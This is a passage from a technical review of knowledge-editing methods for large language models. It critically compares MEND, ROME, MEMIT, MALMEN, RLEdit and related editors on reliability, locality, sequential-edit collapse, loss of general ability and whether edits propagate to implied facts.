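*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports far worse results for MEND. The table gives reliability for single edits on zsRE. It includes ROME because ROME went through the same tests.

| Model | No edit | MEND | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.7% | 18% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3.0% | 36% | 36% |
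| Llama-2-13B | 3.0% | 1.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.2% | 1.7% | 68.5% |

The scoring is stricter. The edited model generates its own answer, up to 50 tokens for the ordinary models and 1,024 for the DeepSeek model, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judges whether the answer agrees with the target. The judge agreed with human annotators on 96% of 250 sampled cases, so its mistakes cannot explain much of the drop. The dataset is not the main difference either, because MEND's scores of 98% on GPT-J and 94% on LLaMA-2 were also on zsRE.

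Stricter scoring alone does not explain MEND's results, though. ROME scored 92% on LLaMA-2 in the EasyEdit test and still reached 80% on Llama-3.1 here, while MEND fell from 94% to 18%. On the two largest models, MEND scored slightly below the unedited model and had almost the same locality, so its edits seem to have had almost no effect.

This looks more like an editor that failed to learn than one whose successes disappear under realistic scoring. MEND needs a separately trained editor for every model, and later models may need different layers, step sizes or training lengths from the defaults. Ren and colleagues ran all the methods through EasyEdit but say little about how they trained MEND's editors. Their results show that MEND does not transfer reliably to newer models without further work, but not how well a carefully trained editor would do.

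The DeepSeek reasoning model writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer, and edits to it can fail in another way. In one of the paper's examples, an edit changed the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, to Dagobert. The edited model first wrote "Dagobert?", then expressed doubt, called Eteocles a Frankish king and answered "Clovis I". A test that checked only the first words would count this edit as a success. In another example, an edit placed the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax", but the model treated Hornax as the star's name and gave the constellation as Hercules. MEND was at least no worse than ROME on this model, and it preserved more unrelated answers (10.5% correct, against 3%).

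Those locality figures are low partly because Ren and colleagues compare answers with the dataset's references instead of the original model's answers. The unedited DeepSeek model gets only 15.5% right. On Llama-3.1, a single MEND edit lowered the score from about 14% to 9%. This is a substantial loss, but it does not mean 91% of answers changed.

A separate check compares the text before and after the edit. After single MEND edits, 0.04% of outputs were identical to the original and 2.26% of tokens matched, the lowest figures of all the methods tested. ROME's were 2.81% and 10.74%. This is a strict test for free-form answers, because one early change in wording can change everything after it. The paper does not name the model used for this check, but it is very unlikely to be either of the two largest, because MEND barely affected locality in those.

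Ren and colleagues also found that a simple alternative, which retrieves stored facts and puts them in the prompt, had the best average over their four measures on all four models. But for single edits on Qwen3-14B, its reliability was 49.3%, well below ROME's 68.5%, so their claim that it beat every weight-changing method under all conditions is too strong.

### The argument from weak directions

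The same paper offers a theory of why weight changes have wide side effects. Take one feed-forward layer and collect its outputs for n ordinary inputs. These outputs do not spread evenly in all directions: they vary a lot along some and hardly at all along others. A singular value decomposition finds these directions, u₁, u₂ and so on, and gives each a singular value σₖ, which measures how much the outputs vary along it. The typical size of the signal in direction uₖ is

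σₖ / √n

Suppose that an edit shifts the layer's output by Δh. The part of this shift that lies along uₖ is cₖ = uₖ · Δh, and its size relative to the normal signal is

Rₖ = |cₖ| √n / σₖ

If Rₖ is greater than 1, the edit has changed the output in that direction by more than its usual variation.

In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 100,000 inputs, the largest singular value is about 4,900 and the smallest about 0.00004. The typical signal is therefore about 16 in the strongest direction and 0.00000012 in the weakest. A shift of 0.01 would be negligible in the strongest direction but about 80,000 times the typical signal in the weakest. Ren and colleagues argue that such distortions pass through later layers and damage unrelated knowledge and reasoning. If successive edits push in the same direction, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits.

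The first part of the argument is sound but nearly restates the definition, since dividing by a very small number gives a large one. The rest depends on whether the model uses the weak directions at all. A later layer with ordinary weights responds to the absolute size of a shift, so a shift of 0.01 need not matter more in a weak direction than in a strong one. Ren and colleagues accept that a large Rₖ does not by itself imply worse behaviour, and they describe the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis.

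To link the distortion to behaviour, they correlated the median Rₖ with reliability as the number of edits grew. The rank correlation was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit, which was not statistically significant. The strong correlations could arise simply because more edits both increase the distortion and lower reliability. They left MEND out because its scores fell to zero too quickly.

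Their measurements for single MEND edits do not fit the theory well. On Llama-3.1, Rₖ exceeded 1 in at most 14 of 4,096 directions in any layer that MEND edits, while for ROME it exceeded 1 in nearly all directions in most of the layers measured. Yet locality was similarly low for both, at 9% for MEND and 7% for ROME. On T5-3B, MEND pushed Rₖ above 1 in 70% to 80% of directions in two of the matrices it edits, but Yao and colleagues found 98% locality for MEND on T5-XL, a model of the same size.

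The measurements may also be flawed. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1, the average size of the shift is 9.00 for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, with the same standard deviation, and in the next layer it drops to between 0.03 and 0.53. Three different weight changes are unlikely to produce shifts of the same size, so something other than the edits may account for much of what the paper measured. The low scores in the paper's tests do not depend on its theory, but the theory adds little to the case against MEND.

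### Costs

Learned editors such as MEND and KE do most of their computation before the first edit, while Knowledge Neurons does its computation at each edit. For ten edits on GPT-J, Yao and colleagues measured about 0.5 seconds for MEND, 2.2 for KE and between 174 and 225 for Knowledge Neurons, depending on the dataset. On LLaMA-7B, Wang and colleagues measured 6.4 seconds for MEND, 7.9 for KE and 426 for Knowledge Neurons. Memory use during editing was similar, at 46 gigabytes for MEND, 49 for KE and 42 for Knowledge Neurons.

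MEND edits quickly, but only after training, which took more than seven hours and over 60 gigabytes of memory on zsRE. In seven hours, Knowledge Neurons could attempt about 1,450 zsRE edits on GPT-J at about 17 seconds each, but only 11% of them, or about 165, would succeed. A user who needs more successful edits than that would save time by training MEND. One who needs only a few would do better with ROME, which took 18 seconds per edit and succeeded 99% of the time, although it must first collect statistics about the model's activations, which can take hours or days.

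Training SLAG took about as long as training MEND, but on a much smaller model. Editing with SLAG should take somewhat longer than editing with KE on the same model, because each SLAG edit can take up to five steps.

The table summarizes what each method requires and how it performs on single edits. The ranges for Knowledge Neurons and MEND come mainly from the shared tests, while SLAG's come from its own paper, so they are not directly comparable.

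| | Knowledge Neurons | MEND | SLAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an edit changes | Value slots of about four neurons | Feed-forward matrices, usually in the last three blocks | Attention and feed-forward matrices |
| Data needed | Several wordings of each fact | Many sample edits with rewordings, and unrelated inputs | About 120,000 training questions for zsRE |
| Preparation | None | About 7 hours to a day of training per model | 7 to 16 hours of training per model |
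| Time per edit | 17 to 43 seconds | 0.05 to 0.6 seconds | No comparable figure; KE takes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds |
| Reliability | 2% to 48% | 74% to 98%; 2% to 36% in the 2026 tests | 88% to 94% on question answering |
| Locality | 16% to 90% | 92% to 98%; 38% for similar subjects on GPT-2 XL | 64% to 80% on random questions; 48% on other facts about the subject |
| Largest model tested | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion, without success; 11 billion with success | 139 million |

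## What happens after many edits

Most of the scores compared so far were measured after a single edit, but keeping a model up to date takes many. An editor can make them in a batch or sequentially. In batch editing, it calculates one weight change for all the edits together, using gradients from the original model. In sequential editing, it makes the edits one after another, so each edit starts from weights that earlier ones have changed. A company with a list of 500 known errors could correct them as a batch, while one that fixes errors as users report them would edit sequentially.

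### Adding up separate edits

MEND edits a batch by calculating a weight change for each edit and adding up the changes. Mitchell and colleagues compared this approach with ENN on zsRE, using BART-base. They trained both methods separately for each batch size.

| Edits in the batch | MEND, edit success | ENN, edit success | MEND, accuracy lost | ENN, accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 0.2 points | Under 0.1 points |
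| 5 | 97% | 94% | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 25 | 89% | 35% | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 75 | 78% | 16% | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 125 | 67% | 11% | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |

The paper's text reports that MEND achieved 96% success on 25 edits and lost less than 1% of accuracy, a better result than the paper's table shows. The decline by 75 edits is clear with either figure. A batch of 125 edits still produced more successes than a batch of 25, roughly 84 compared with 22, but it also left about 40 failures to find and repair.

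*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, tested much larger batches of edits on GPT-J. On the CounterFact dataset, an edit counts as successful if the false target becomes more probable than the true answer. MEND worked well there for one edit, but had declined rapidly by six and lost all its effectiveness before 1,000. The table shows the results for 10,000 edits.

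| Method | zsRE, target given | zsRE, unrelated questions correct | CounterFact, edit success | CounterFact, true answer still ahead for similar subjects | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4% | 27.0% | 15.2% | 83.5% | – |
| MEND | 19.4% | 22.4% | 15.7% | 83.0% | 98 seconds |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 24.1% | 99.4% | 46.9% | 29 minutes |
| ROME, one edit at a time | 21.0% | 0.9% | 50.2% | 50.2% | 12.3 hours |
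| MEMIT | 96.7% | 26.6% | 98.9% | 73.7% | 7.4 hours |

MEND was by far the fastest method, but at this scale its edits made the model worse on zsRE and changed almost nothing on CounterFact, a result that Meng and colleagues call curious and do not explain. Fine-tuning succeeded much more often, but after its CounterFact edits the model could no longer write normal text.

The test put MEND at a disadvantage because its editor was trained only on single edits. In Mitchell and colleagues' own test, the editor was trained on batches of the same size as those it was tested on.

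### MALMEN and the least-squares repair

Adding the changes together ignores the effect that each one has on the other edits. Let uⱼ be the layer's input at token j, Sⱼ the weight change that the editor proposes there, and dⱼ = Sⱼuⱼ the change this makes to the layer's output. After adding up all n changes, the output at token j moves by

(S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) uⱼ = dⱼ + (the sum of Sᵢuⱼ over every other token i)

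The second term is interference. Suppose a layer with two inputs and one output receives two edits. The first should raise the output by 1 for the input (1, 0), and the second should lower it by 1 for the input (0.8, 0.6). The weight changes (1, 0) and (−0.8, −0.6) each do this exactly when applied alone. Their sum is (0.2, −0.6), which raises the first output by only 0.2 and lowers the second by only 0.2, so each edit keeps a fifth of its intended effect. If both edits were meant to raise the output by 1, their sum would raise it by 1.8 for each input.

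Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, replaced the sum with a least-squares problem. Their method, MALMEN, keeps MEND's editor network. It collects the inputs uⱼ as the columns of a matrix U and the desired output changes dⱼ as the columns of D, then looks for the single weight change S that minimises

‖SU − D‖² + λ‖S‖²

The solution is

S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹

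where I is the identity matrix. In the example, if λ is close to zero, S is about (1, −3), which gives both edits their full effect. But this is also a much larger weight change. For an unrelated question with the layer input (0, 1), it lowers the output by 3, compared with 0.6 for the simple sum. Two edits with similar inputs and opposite aims are expensive to satisfy, and the cost falls on other questions.

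The constant λ limits this problem by penalising large changes, and MALMEN learns a separate value for each matrix. λ also makes the calculation possible when a batch has too few different inputs to determine S. Without λ, a batch of 512 edits had a success rate of 0% on GPT-2, and training on BERT stopped with an error.

With λ, the same 512 edits on GPT-2 succeeded 99.7% of the time, compared with 52.2% when Tan and colleagues added the changes instead. Accuracy on unrelated questions was almost the same, at 16.5% with λ and 17.0% without, so the drawback seen in the small example did not appear there. On GPT-J, 99.7% of 8,192 edits succeeded, and the model gave the target answer for 92.8% of rewordings. Tan and colleagues report that MALMEN edited over a hundred times as many facts on GPT-J as a version of MEND they trained on simultaneous edits, with similar performance.

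MALMEN also needs far less memory in training. It first collects the gradient of the losses with respect to the edited matrices, which stays the same size however many edits there are, and then runs the editor on a few edits at a time. MALMEN took 12.25 hours, including training, to edit 16,384 facts in GPT-J, while MEMIT took 33.75 hours.

### Why a learned editor fails in a sequence

A learned editor such as MEND trains on gradients from the original weights, but in a sequence of edits, only the first starts from those weights. Later edits use gradients computed on an already edited model. The inputs to the edited matrices also change, except at the lowest one, because nothing below it has been edited.

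Very short sequences of edits can still work. Mitchell and colleagues corrected a small T5 model's answers about who was prime minister of India and then of the UK, and the model gave both new answers. But Yao and colleagues found that MEND performed well after one edit and much worse after ten. SLAG avoided such a collapse because it had been trained on series of ten edits, although many of its edits still failed.

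Methods without a trained editor also deteriorate, so an outdated editor cannot be the whole explanation. In Yao and colleagues' tests, ROME worked well up to ten edits but had degraded by 100, and MEMIT declined more slowly beyond 100. SERAC and T-Patcher, which do not change the original weights, stayed fairly stable. Later edits can overwrite earlier ones or damage the model even if the method calculates each edit correctly for the current weights.

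An experiment by Li and colleagues bears on both explanations. They made 8,000 zsRE edits in 400 batches of 20, and included versions of MEND and MALMEN whose editors they retrained for each new edit. The table gives reliability after the last batch.

| Method | LLaMA-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEND, retrained | 0% | 8.8% | 0% |
| MALMEN | 9.9% | 46.6% | 0% |
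| MALMEN, retrained | 12.2% | 57.0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 86.8% | 81.2% | 0% |
| RLEdit | 89.4% | 84.4% | 71.1% |

Retraining hardly helped, although it should fix an outdated editor. This suggests that overwriting and accumulated damage account for much of the failure. However, the retraining must have been very brief, because the retrained MEND took 5.9 seconds per edit on average, or about two minutes per batch, while training a MEND editor for zsRE normally takes hours. More thorough retraining might have worked better, but few users could do it for every batch.

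### RLEdit and SLAG

RLEdit, Li and colleagues' own method, trains the editor on a long sequence so that it can adapt to a changing model without retraining. After each edit t, it calculates

loss on edit t + Σ μᵗ⁻ⁱ (loss on edit i) + η‖weight change‖²

where the sum covers the previous k edits. The loss on each edit has the same two parts as MEND's. The factor μ makes older edits count less. If μ were 0.5, the previous edit would have half the weight of the current one, and the edit before that a quarter. The last term discourages large weight changes. Training adds up these totals over the whole sequence, with a discount for later steps, and only then adjusts the editor.

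Like SLAG, RLEdit trains its editor on models that contain the editor's own earlier edits, but it also penalises forgetting those edits. Its loss includes the KL divergence from the original model, so it increases as small side effects build up over many edits. RLEdit optimises the total loss over the sequence, so a failure late in the sequence can in principle change how the editor makes early edits, which SLAG's stop-gradient prevents.

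Li and colleagues train their editor by backpropagating the total loss directly through it, much as SLAG and MEND do, so their method differs from SLAG mainly in the loss and the length of the sequence. They describe it as reinforcement learning, with the editor as the agent, each weight change as an action and the negative loss as the reward.

Li and colleagues also trained MEND and MALMEN in this way. When they made 2,000 edits in 20 batches, the two editors' scores rose by an average of 23% and 52% respectively. In the 8,000-edit test, each RLEdit edit took about 0.22 seconds, including its share of the training time, compared with 6 seconds or more for MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

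### One edit at a time

All these sequences apply edits in batches. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, from November 2026, tests the stricter case in which every edit is a separate weight change. The table gives the paper's reliability figures for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, with its own method in the last row.

| Method | CounterFact, 300 edits | CounterFact, 6,000 edits | zsRE, 300 edits | zsRE, 6,000 edits |
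|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEND | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RLEdit | 88.0% | 0% | 93.8% | 0% |
| MEMIT, batch-equivalent | 99.3% | 96.4% | 97.4% | 97.7% |

MEND's generalisation and locality were also zero after 300 edits, so the model answered even unrelated questions incorrectly. The results on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J were the same. On all three models, RLEdit still worked well after 300 edits but had failed completely by 6,000.

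According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, RLEdit fails because it takes earlier edits into account only while training its editor. After training, the editor receives the gradient for the current edit but has no record of what it must preserve. The number of weight changes probably matters too, and may limit the method more than the number of facts. Li and colleagues' 8,000 edits changed the weights only 400 times, while 6,000 single edits change them 6,000 times. RLEdit's reliability on zsRE was 93.8% after 300 weight changes that each added one fact, and 89.4% after 400 that each added 20. A user who can wait could collect corrections and apply them in batches.

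### Turning a sequence back into a batch

The method in the last row of the table avoids the problem by making the order in which edits arrive irrelevant. It builds on MEMIT, which solves a least-squares problem much like MALMEN's. For each new fact, MEMIT uses a key k, which is the input to the edited matrix, and a residual r, which is the change needed in the matrix's output. Another matrix, C₀, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and protects existing knowledge. When MEMIT is applied repeatedly, it protects that knowledge but not the facts added by earlier edits. AlphaEdit also protects the keys of earlier edits, but according to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* it too failed after about 2,000 single edits on LLaMA3.

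The batch-equivalent version keeps two running totals and the original weights W₀:

A = λC₀ + (sum of kkᵀ over all edits so far)

B = (sum of rkᵀ over all edits so far)

W = W₀ + BA⁻¹

Each new edit adds one term to each sum, and the method then recalculates W from the original weights. The result is the same as applying all the edits so far in one batch. Memory use doesn't grow with the number of edits, since the sizes of A and B are fixed. The result matches a single batch only if the method treats each edited layer independently, because otherwise a change in one layer alters the keys of the next.

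The paper reports that its method takes nine hours to make 10,000 edits on LLaMA-3-8B, compared with 15 to 18 for MEMIT, AlphaEdit and a related method. But that time relies on a shortcut that updates the inverse of A step by step, which lets rounding errors build up. On Qwen3-8B, success after 10,000 CounterFact edits was 81.2% with the shortcut and 91.3% without it. The accurate version inverts A afresh each time, as the older methods do with their own matrices, so it is probably little or no faster than they are.

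The same study explains the collapse of older methods by the growth of the weights. Let ‖W‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a matrix. After t edits, its upper bounds are

ignoring earlier edits: ‖W‖ ≤ ‖W₀‖ + c₁t

protecting the keys of earlier edits: ‖W‖ ≤ ‖W₀‖ + c₂(1 + log t)

batch-equivalent: ‖W‖ ≤ ‖W₀‖ + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. At t = 10,000, the second bound allows about ten times as much growth as the third. In the experiments, the three kinds of method collapsed in the predicted order: those that ignore earlier edits within a few hundred, those that protect them after thousands, and the batch-equivalent ones not at all within 10,000.

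The bounds are less informative about the collapse itself. They assume that the keys and residuals stay within fixed limits, but according to the paper, these can grow along with the weights when a model is close to failing. Large weights could therefore be partly a symptom of the collapse. The batch-equivalent weights were also still growing at the end of the range tested. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, ‖W‖ rose from 170 after 1,000 CounterFact edits to 212 after 10,000. The theory covers ROME's descendants but not MEND, SLAG or Knowledge Neurons.

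Leaving the original weights unchanged prevents this kind of collapse but doesn't guarantee good edits. After 10,000 CounterFact edits on LLaMA3, GRACE produced the target answer for every edit prompt but for only 13.8% of rewordings, and SERAC's edits all failed. A batch-equivalent form of AlphaEdit succeeded on 92.5% of edit prompts and 71.4% of rewordings. SERAC's locality score was only 21.6% even though it had not changed the model, so this score must depend on how many reference answers the original model gets right. The batch-equivalent AlphaEdit's locality score of 20.8% is therefore close to the best possible.

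### Loss of general ability

Locality tests use short factual questions, but an edit can also damage a model's ability to reason, summarise or follow a conversation. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested for such damage on eight tasks, including school mathematics, dialogue, summarisation and sentiment analysis. They edited GPT-2 XL and two 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with Knowledge Neurons, MEND, ROME and MEMIT, using facts from zsRE.

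A single Knowledge Neurons edit reduced performance to nearly zero on all eight tasks. With ROME, scores fluctuated but gradually declined as edits accumulated. Gu and colleagues tested MEND and MEMIT with single batches of different sizes, and performance fell in most cases as the batch grew.

The collapse after one Knowledge Neurons edit is surprising, because Dai and colleagues' edits to BERT raised perplexity on other relations only moderately. One possible reason is that BERT rescales the hidden state after every layer, while GPT-2 and LLaMA rescale only the input to each layer. In those two models, a large vector in a value slot can therefore dominate the hidden state through the last layer. The damage also varies between models, with far better locality on GPT-J than on T5-XL.

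Gu and colleagues attribute the loss of ability to excessive changes in the weights. After one ROME edit on GPT-2 XL, 20% of the entries in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7%. That share rose to 73% after 15 edits. This fits ROME's gradual decline, but the total amount of change can't be the only cause, because Knowledge Neurons changes far fewer weights than ROME but did far more harm.

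RECT is meant to limit the side effects of editing. It keeps the 40% of weight changes that are largest in relative terms and cancels the rest. It preserved over 94% of ROME's and MEMIT's reliability and generalisation and protected performance on most tasks better, though sentiment analysis remained a problem. Its benefit doesn't last through long sequences of edits. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, RECT and three similar corrections were applied to a version of AlphaEdit that ignores earlier edits, and they delayed the model's collapse by a few hundred edits at most.

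The November 2026 study also measured general ability over 10,000 single edits. These are the results for batch-equivalent MEMIT on Qwen3-8B with CounterFact:

| Test | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification (SST-2) | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| Inference between sentences (NLI) | 83.5% | 80.5% |

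Every score is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests that each test had only about 200 questions. Changes of two or three points would then be within the margin of error. The results rule out a collapse but not a slow decline. All four tasks are also easier than writing a long answer or solving a problem in several steps.

These measurements cover only methods descended from ROME. The study scored MEND and RLEdit on the edits but not on general ability, although a model that fails every unrelated question is unlikely to do well on anything else. The best evidence that a learned editor can preserve general ability comes from Li and colleagues, who found that a LLaMA-3-8B model edited with RLEdit performed about as well as the original on six language-understanding tests after 3,000 zsRE edits in 30 batches. None of these studies tested SLAG.

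## Whether an edited model applies the new fact consistently

An edit can change answers it should leave alone, or fail to change related answers that it should. Mitchell and colleagues found both errors with MEND. After they edited a small T5 model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, it also named him as vice president. Mexico abolished that office in 1917, so the model's earlier answer, "Yadier Benjamin Ramos", was wrong too, and this particular mistake did no measurable harm.

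In a larger T5 model with 770 million parameters, MEND edits made some correct answers wrong. After an edit naming Opel as the maker of the Astra, the model still attributed the Mustang to Ford and the Wrangler to Jeep, but it attributed Ford's F-150 and Volkswagen's Golf to Opel. After another edit, it correctly attributed *Thriller* to Michael Jackson and *Dark Side of the Moon* to Pink Floyd, but it also attributed AC/DC's *Back in Black* to Jackson. It is unclear from these questions why the Opel edit changed the answer for the F-150 but not for the Mustang.

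The same model also changed too little in one case. Mitchell and colleagues edited it to name Skidmore, Owings & Merrill as the designer of the Burj Khalifa. It gave the new answer when asked which firm was behind the design, but gave its old answer, "Jumeirah Group", when asked the clumsier question "What firm did the Burj Khalifa?"

Ordinary generalisation tests can detect that failure because it concerns a rewording, but they can't detect a failure on an implied fact. For example, a model that names Boris Johnson as prime minister should also deny that he is a private citizen. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets contain no questions about implied facts. They attribute the excessive spread of edits to training on unrelated questions whose answers were too easy to preserve.

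### Belief graphs

Hase and colleagues built belief graphs to show how editing one statement affects a model's answers to others. They reversed the model's answer to each statement in turn and drew an arrow from that statement to every other one whose answer changed. They made the edits with ordinary optimisers, so the graphs show the effects of fine-tuning on RoBERTa-base, not those of SLAG.

| | FEVER | LeapOfThought |
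|---|---|---|
| Statements | 10,444 | 8,642 |
| Arrows | 1.88 million | 9.71 million |
| Answers changed by an average edit | 180 | 1,124 |
| Answers changed by each of the most disruptive 5% of edits | At least 390 | At least 3,087 |
| Correct answers spoiled by each of the most harmful 5% of edits | At least 211 | At least 2,752 |
| Edits that change each of the most fragile 5% of answers | At least 1,088 | At least 5,347 |
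| Transitivity | 66.64% | 24.38% |

An average edit changed 1.7% of the other answers on FEVER and 13% on LeapOfThought. On FEVER, the 5% of answers that changed most often accounted for at least 30% of all changes, while the 5% of edits that changed the most other answers caused at least 11%. These figures are lower bounds, but they suggest that how far an edit spreads depends more on which answers are easily changed than on which statement is edited.

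Hase and colleagues looked for reasons why reversing one particular claim changed the model's answer to another, but found none and described the connections as essentially random. For example, reversing a claim about which album contains the song "Hot Right Now" changed the answer to a claim about when the singer Bessie Smith died. Reversing the claim about Smith's death in turn changed the answer about who wrote *Despicable Me 2*.

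Transitivity is the share of cases in which editing A changes C, given that editing A changes B and editing B changes C. Hase and colleagues expect 100% from a logically consistent model, provided that no other belief interferes. As an example of interference, suppose a model's answers are that it is dry outside, an automatic sprinkler is on and the lawn is wet. Editing the model to answer that it is raining should change its answer about the sprinkler, and editing only the sprinkler answer to "off" should change its answer about the lawn. But rain also wets the lawn, so the first edit should leave the answer about the lawn unchanged.

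A model can score high without reasoning soundly. The "Hot Right Now" chain is transitive because the first edit also changed the answer about *Despicable Me 2*, but its three claims are unrelated. If many edits push the model towards "false", they will all tend to change the same fragile "true" answers, producing transitive chains even among unrelated claims. On LeapOfThought, the score of 24.38% is only about twice what randomly placed arrows would give.

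The model was inconsistent even before editing. If being a vertebrate implies having a brain, a model that labels "vipers have brains" false should also label "vipers are vertebrates" false. Hase and colleagues' model followed this rule in only 16.5% of cases, probably because it labeled about 94% of the underlying facts true regardless of its answers about their consequences. Correcting a fact with SLAG raised accuracy on the statements that fact implied from 58.3% to 75.5%.

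### Questions that follow from the edit

Yao and colleagues call an editor's success on related questions portability. Their test adds three kinds of question to zsRE. The first uses another name for the subject. The second reverses a two-way relation. If an edit gives a person a new spouse, the question asks whom that spouse is married to. The third requires combining the edit with another fact. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model should say he spent his student years in Ann Arbor instead of Dublin. For this third kind, the researchers first checked that the model knew the other fact, in this case that the University of Michigan is in Ann Arbor.

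| Method, on GPT-J | Another name for the subject | Reversed relation | One further step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 73.0% | 8.1% | 1.3% |
| SERAC | 17.8% | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| T-Patcher | 96.7% | 33.6% | 3.1% |
| MEND | 42.5% | 0.0% | 11.3% |
| ROME | 37.4% | 46.4% | 50.9% |
| MEMIT | 27.7% | 47.7% | 52.7% |
| IKE | 88.8% | 93.0% | 55.4% |

After MEND edited the same model, the model gave the target for 98% of edit inputs and 98% of rewordings. It succeeded on 42% of questions that used another name for the subject and failed every reversed question. The right answer to a reversed question is the subject of the edit, so a model that tends to repeat the target, as T5 did with Opel, will get it wrong.

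IKE did best overall, probably because it puts the new fact in the prompt, where the model can use it like any other text. ROME and MEMIT answered about half of the one-step questions correctly. Yao and colleagues give no scores for the unedited model, so it is hard to tell how much of that success came from the edits. They did not include Knowledge Neurons or SLAG in this test.

RippleEdits, which Cohen and colleagues released in 2023, covers more kinds of consequence. The examples below illustrate its six categories.

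| Category | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Ann becomes Bob's sister, so Bob becomes Ann's brother | Yes |
| Compositionality I | The birth year of the UK's prime minister, after an edit naming a new one | Yes |
| Compositionality II | The prime minister of the country whose capital is London | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | The prime minister of Britain | Yes |
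| Forgetfulness | Bob's other sisters, after Ann is added | No |
| Relation specificity | The capital of the UK | No |

Liu and colleagues, who developed PropMEND, found that a model can answer many of these questions by copying from the edit. In their test set, the text of the edit contains the answer to 46% of the questions whose answers should change. On the other 54%, standard MEND scored 8.2%, MEMIT 12.7% and PropMEND 22.4%.

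PropMEND scored the same on these questions as the unedited model did with the new fact placed before the question. Both scores are low partly because the model lacks other knowledge. If it doesn't know who Keir Starmer's siblings are, it can't name the prime minister's siblings, even if an edit successfully teaches it that Starmer is prime minister. The original RippleEdits procedure filters out questions that depend on facts the model doesn't know, but Liu and colleagues kept them so that they could test every method on the same questions.

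Some of PropMEND's improvement on implied facts may come from the edited model getting better at this type of question in general, rather than from applying the new fact. PropMEND also raised accuracy by almost eight points on questions whose answers should stay the same, and a sentence about one fact can hardly teach a model those answers. Training on thousands of similar questions presumably made the edited model better at both kinds.

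Liu and colleagues' second dataset reduces the problem of missing knowledge by linking an invented person to places the model can already answer questions about. In one edit, Adam Jacobson was born in the US, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and later lived in China. One test question is what currency is used in the country where he was born. PropMEND's accuracy fell sharply on this dataset when both the entities and the relations were new.

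### A benchmark built from logical rules

Writing such questions by hand is slow. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, automate the work with software that searches a knowledge graph for regularities. One example in the paper is the rule

spouse(X, Y) and citizenship(X, Z) ⇒ nationality(Y, Z)

A language model then writes questions based on the rules. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues edited GPT-2 models and scored the models' answers with F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. The table shows results on MLaKE, one of their two datasets.

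| Editor and model | F1 on edited facts | F1 on related facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 medium | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| ROME, GPT-2 large | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Fine-tuning, GPT-2 large | 24.6 | 0.5 |
| Knowledge Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 1.3 | 14.3 |

The best F1 for any editor on the edited facts was 24.6, so most edits failed even on the direct question. Knowledge Neurons scored only 1.3 on the same facts, and a model that hasn't learned a new fact cannot apply it to related ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that existing editors insert facts accurately but fail on their consequences, or its conclusion that Knowledge Neurons gives more promising results.

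The score of 14.3 probably reflects what GPT-2 XL had learned before it was edited. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues take the reference answers from DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia, which means many of them do not depend on any edit. One sample question asks for Carl Sagan's occupation. Another wrongly gives Cornell as the university where he studied; he taught there but studied at the University of Chicago. Without scores for the unedited models, the benchmark is weak evidence of whether edits spread as they should.

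### Predicting which answers will change

An edit's side effects would be easier to control if the editor knew in advance where to look. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, predict them from the unedited model. For each fact, their method takes the hidden state h at the last token of the subject, in the last of the layers that causal tracing marks as important for facts. The predicted interaction between facts i and j is the cosine of the angle between the two hidden states:

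CLARE(i, j) = cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

The researchers tested this on three models with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two related editors. For each model they took 1,000 pairs of facts, one to edit and one to watch. They measured how far the edit moved the model's raw scores for the next token, and how much it changed the log probability of the original answer to the watched fact. The rank correlation between prediction and effect ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. GradSim, an older method that compares gradients, had correlations of 0.31 to 0.69, was slower and needed more memory.

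Such a correlation is likely given how these editors work. In the earlier worked example, an edit with layer input u changed the output for another input v in proportion to u · v. ROME and the methods based on it calculate their changes from the model's state at the last token of the subject, so two facts with similar states there should receive similar changes. The correlations may also be higher than for randomly chosen pairs, because Baser and colleagues selected pairs that covered a wide range of effects under AlphaEdit.

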